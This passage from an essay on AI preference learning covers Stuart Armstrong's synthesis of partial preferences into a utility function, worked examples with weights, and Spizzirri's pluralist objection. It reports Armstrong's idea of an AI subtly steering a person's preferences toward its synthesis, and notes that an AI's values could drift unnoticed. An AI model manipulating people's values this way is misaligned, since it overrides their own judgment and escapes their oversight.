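Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed a way to construct a ranking from what goes on in a person's head. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an AI does most of the inference once people have built in the right assumptions.

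The method starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as whether the person is rich or poor. The AI would collect these, partly by asking simple hypothetical questions, and estimate how strongly the person holds each one. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and add them up. Higher-order preferences, such as wishing to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.

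Armstrong doesn't expect contradictions to be much of an obstacle, because preferences are seldom completely opposed. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could satisfy both by doing charity work and playing aggressive online games. He wants a single utility function because he thinks utility functions are more likely to stay stable when an agent can modify itself, which is a different reason from the sure-loss argument.

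Part of this procedure discovers what someone values. If a man wants to date a particular woman only because he mistakenly expects to be happy and respected, the AI would keep happiness and respect as his preferences and steer him away from her. This resembles working out what Miriam would want if she learned she was already immune to flu.

Nadia, from the earlier example, gives freedom a weight of 5 and security a weight of 4. Suppose she wishes she cared less about security, and is offered a job with one more unit of freedom and two fewer units of security.

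| Effect of her wish on security's weight | Freedom | Security | Total for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| Reduced by a quarter | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Reduced by half | 5 | 2 | +1 |

Given how she currently weighs her values, Nadia would almost always turn this job down. If her wish halves the weight of security, the synthesis recommends taking the job. She may endorse that result, but she didn't already rank her options that way, and whether the recommendation changes depends on how much the designers let her wish count.

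Armstrong calls it a normative assumption that the contents of people's mental models are their preferences. He aims for an adequate synthesis of those preferences rather than the uniquely correct one, and he hopes that different ways of combining them would all avoid disasters. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the method for a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and doing so suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine them. A different method could rank the same person's preferences differently.

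He also considers having the AI subtly steer a person's preferences towards the synthesis, if it is confident that the result is safe, because people might reject any account of their "true preferences" that came from a machine. The procedure would then be changing the person's values to match the synthesis.

### Reflection with the person

A less intrusive approach is to show Vera her cycle and let her decide what to change. Asking people about inconsistencies can also correct an observer's mistakes, but here the inconsistency is Vera's own, since the observer has understood her perfectly.

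Sometimes reflection would uncover a preference that Vera already had. If she realises she had overlooked how insecure job B is, her existing concern for security might lead her to reverse her preference for B over A, leaving the ranking A, C, B. But she might equally find nothing wrong with any of the three comparisons and decide that she has to give one up. Her new ranking would then be a decision about what to value from now on.

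An observer could test whether reflection uncovered her ranking or the conversation created it by repeating the exercise. If she settles on the same ranking however the observer presents the jobs, reflection has probably uncovered something stable. If she puts A first when the conversation starts with security and C first when it starts with benevolence, part of the ranking came from the conversation. The observer has to start fresh each time, or use similar people, because she may repeat her first answer just to be consistent. Armstrong also worries that questions can create preferences where none existed, and that longer interactions make this more likely.

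### Leaving the conflict open and asking

A program could also leave gaps in someone's ranking and ask her about them when they matter. In the example of the two careers, money gets between 40% and 60% of the weight and interest gets the rest, so a point of money is worth between 2/3 and 3/2 points of interest. If one option is a point better on money, the program can recommend it when it is less than 2/3 of a point worse on interest, and reject it when it is more than 3/2 points worse. It needs to ask her only about trades in between.

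This adds less to her values than the other procedures do, if the program treats her answers correctly. If she says "law" only because she has to answer, the program should record that she chose law this time, without inferring that money counts for more than half. It should also follow Thornley's rule and avoid later offers that would leave her with a worse version of something she turned down. If it updated her weights after every arbitrary answer, it would gradually turn those answers into a precise ranking.

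A program that manages someone's savings may need to ask her many questions about her values, and it may have to act overnight, when she can't answer. It can still rule out any option that is worse than another under every weighting of her values that she accepts, but it has to choose among the remaining options for her.

### The pluralist objection

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that none of this really solves the problem. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, a utility function must weight them arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orderings or leave some out.

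Spizzirri thinks that leaving the conflict open only postpones the difficulty. A program can keep every option that no other option beats on every value, but it must pick one when it acts. It then has to use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person every time. Asking every time is impractical, and he thinks a program that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned with her values. He also rejects using higher-order preferences to settle the conflict, because they are values too and can conflict. Nadia might wish that she cared less about security and also wish that she were a more responsible parent. Settling that conflict would require a still higher preference, and so on, until someone stopped at an arbitrary point.

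The best answer is that most options can be compared even when the values involved have no common measure. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, a hypothetical bad sculptor, even if nobody can convert musical creativity into units of sculptural creativity. Similarly, most people who care about both liberty and equality would accept a trivial restriction on liberty to prevent extreme poverty. An agent with conflicting values can therefore still have a ranking, though it may have gaps. Higher-order preferences can reduce these gaps, even if they never close them all.

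Where there is a gap in a person's ranking, an arbitrary choice doesn't go against their values. Spizzirri claims that it does, but this assumes that a choice must rest on a ranking, which is the first premise of the sure-loss argument in another form. If a woman's values put neither of two careers above the other, she acts on her values whichever she picks, and so does a program that picks for her.

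His objection has more force when a program makes the same kind of choice many times. In his example, a system that moderates online content must balance free expression against safety. If it settled every open case in favour of safety, each decision might be defensible, but together they could leave a forum where hardly anyone could say anything controversial. A person who wanted some of each value, like the man who booked the guided tour, would object to the pattern even if they couldn't identify a single wrong decision. The system would need to keep track of its past choices and compare whole policies as well as individual posts.

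Spizzirri mainly objects to a specification that stops changing. He proposes that an AI system settle conflicts case by case and keep its answers open to revision, which he describes as a way of living with pluralism. He concedes that values developed this way might drift from human values without anyone noticing. A person who saw the system favour safety more each year would need to know whether it was learning her priorities or developing its own.
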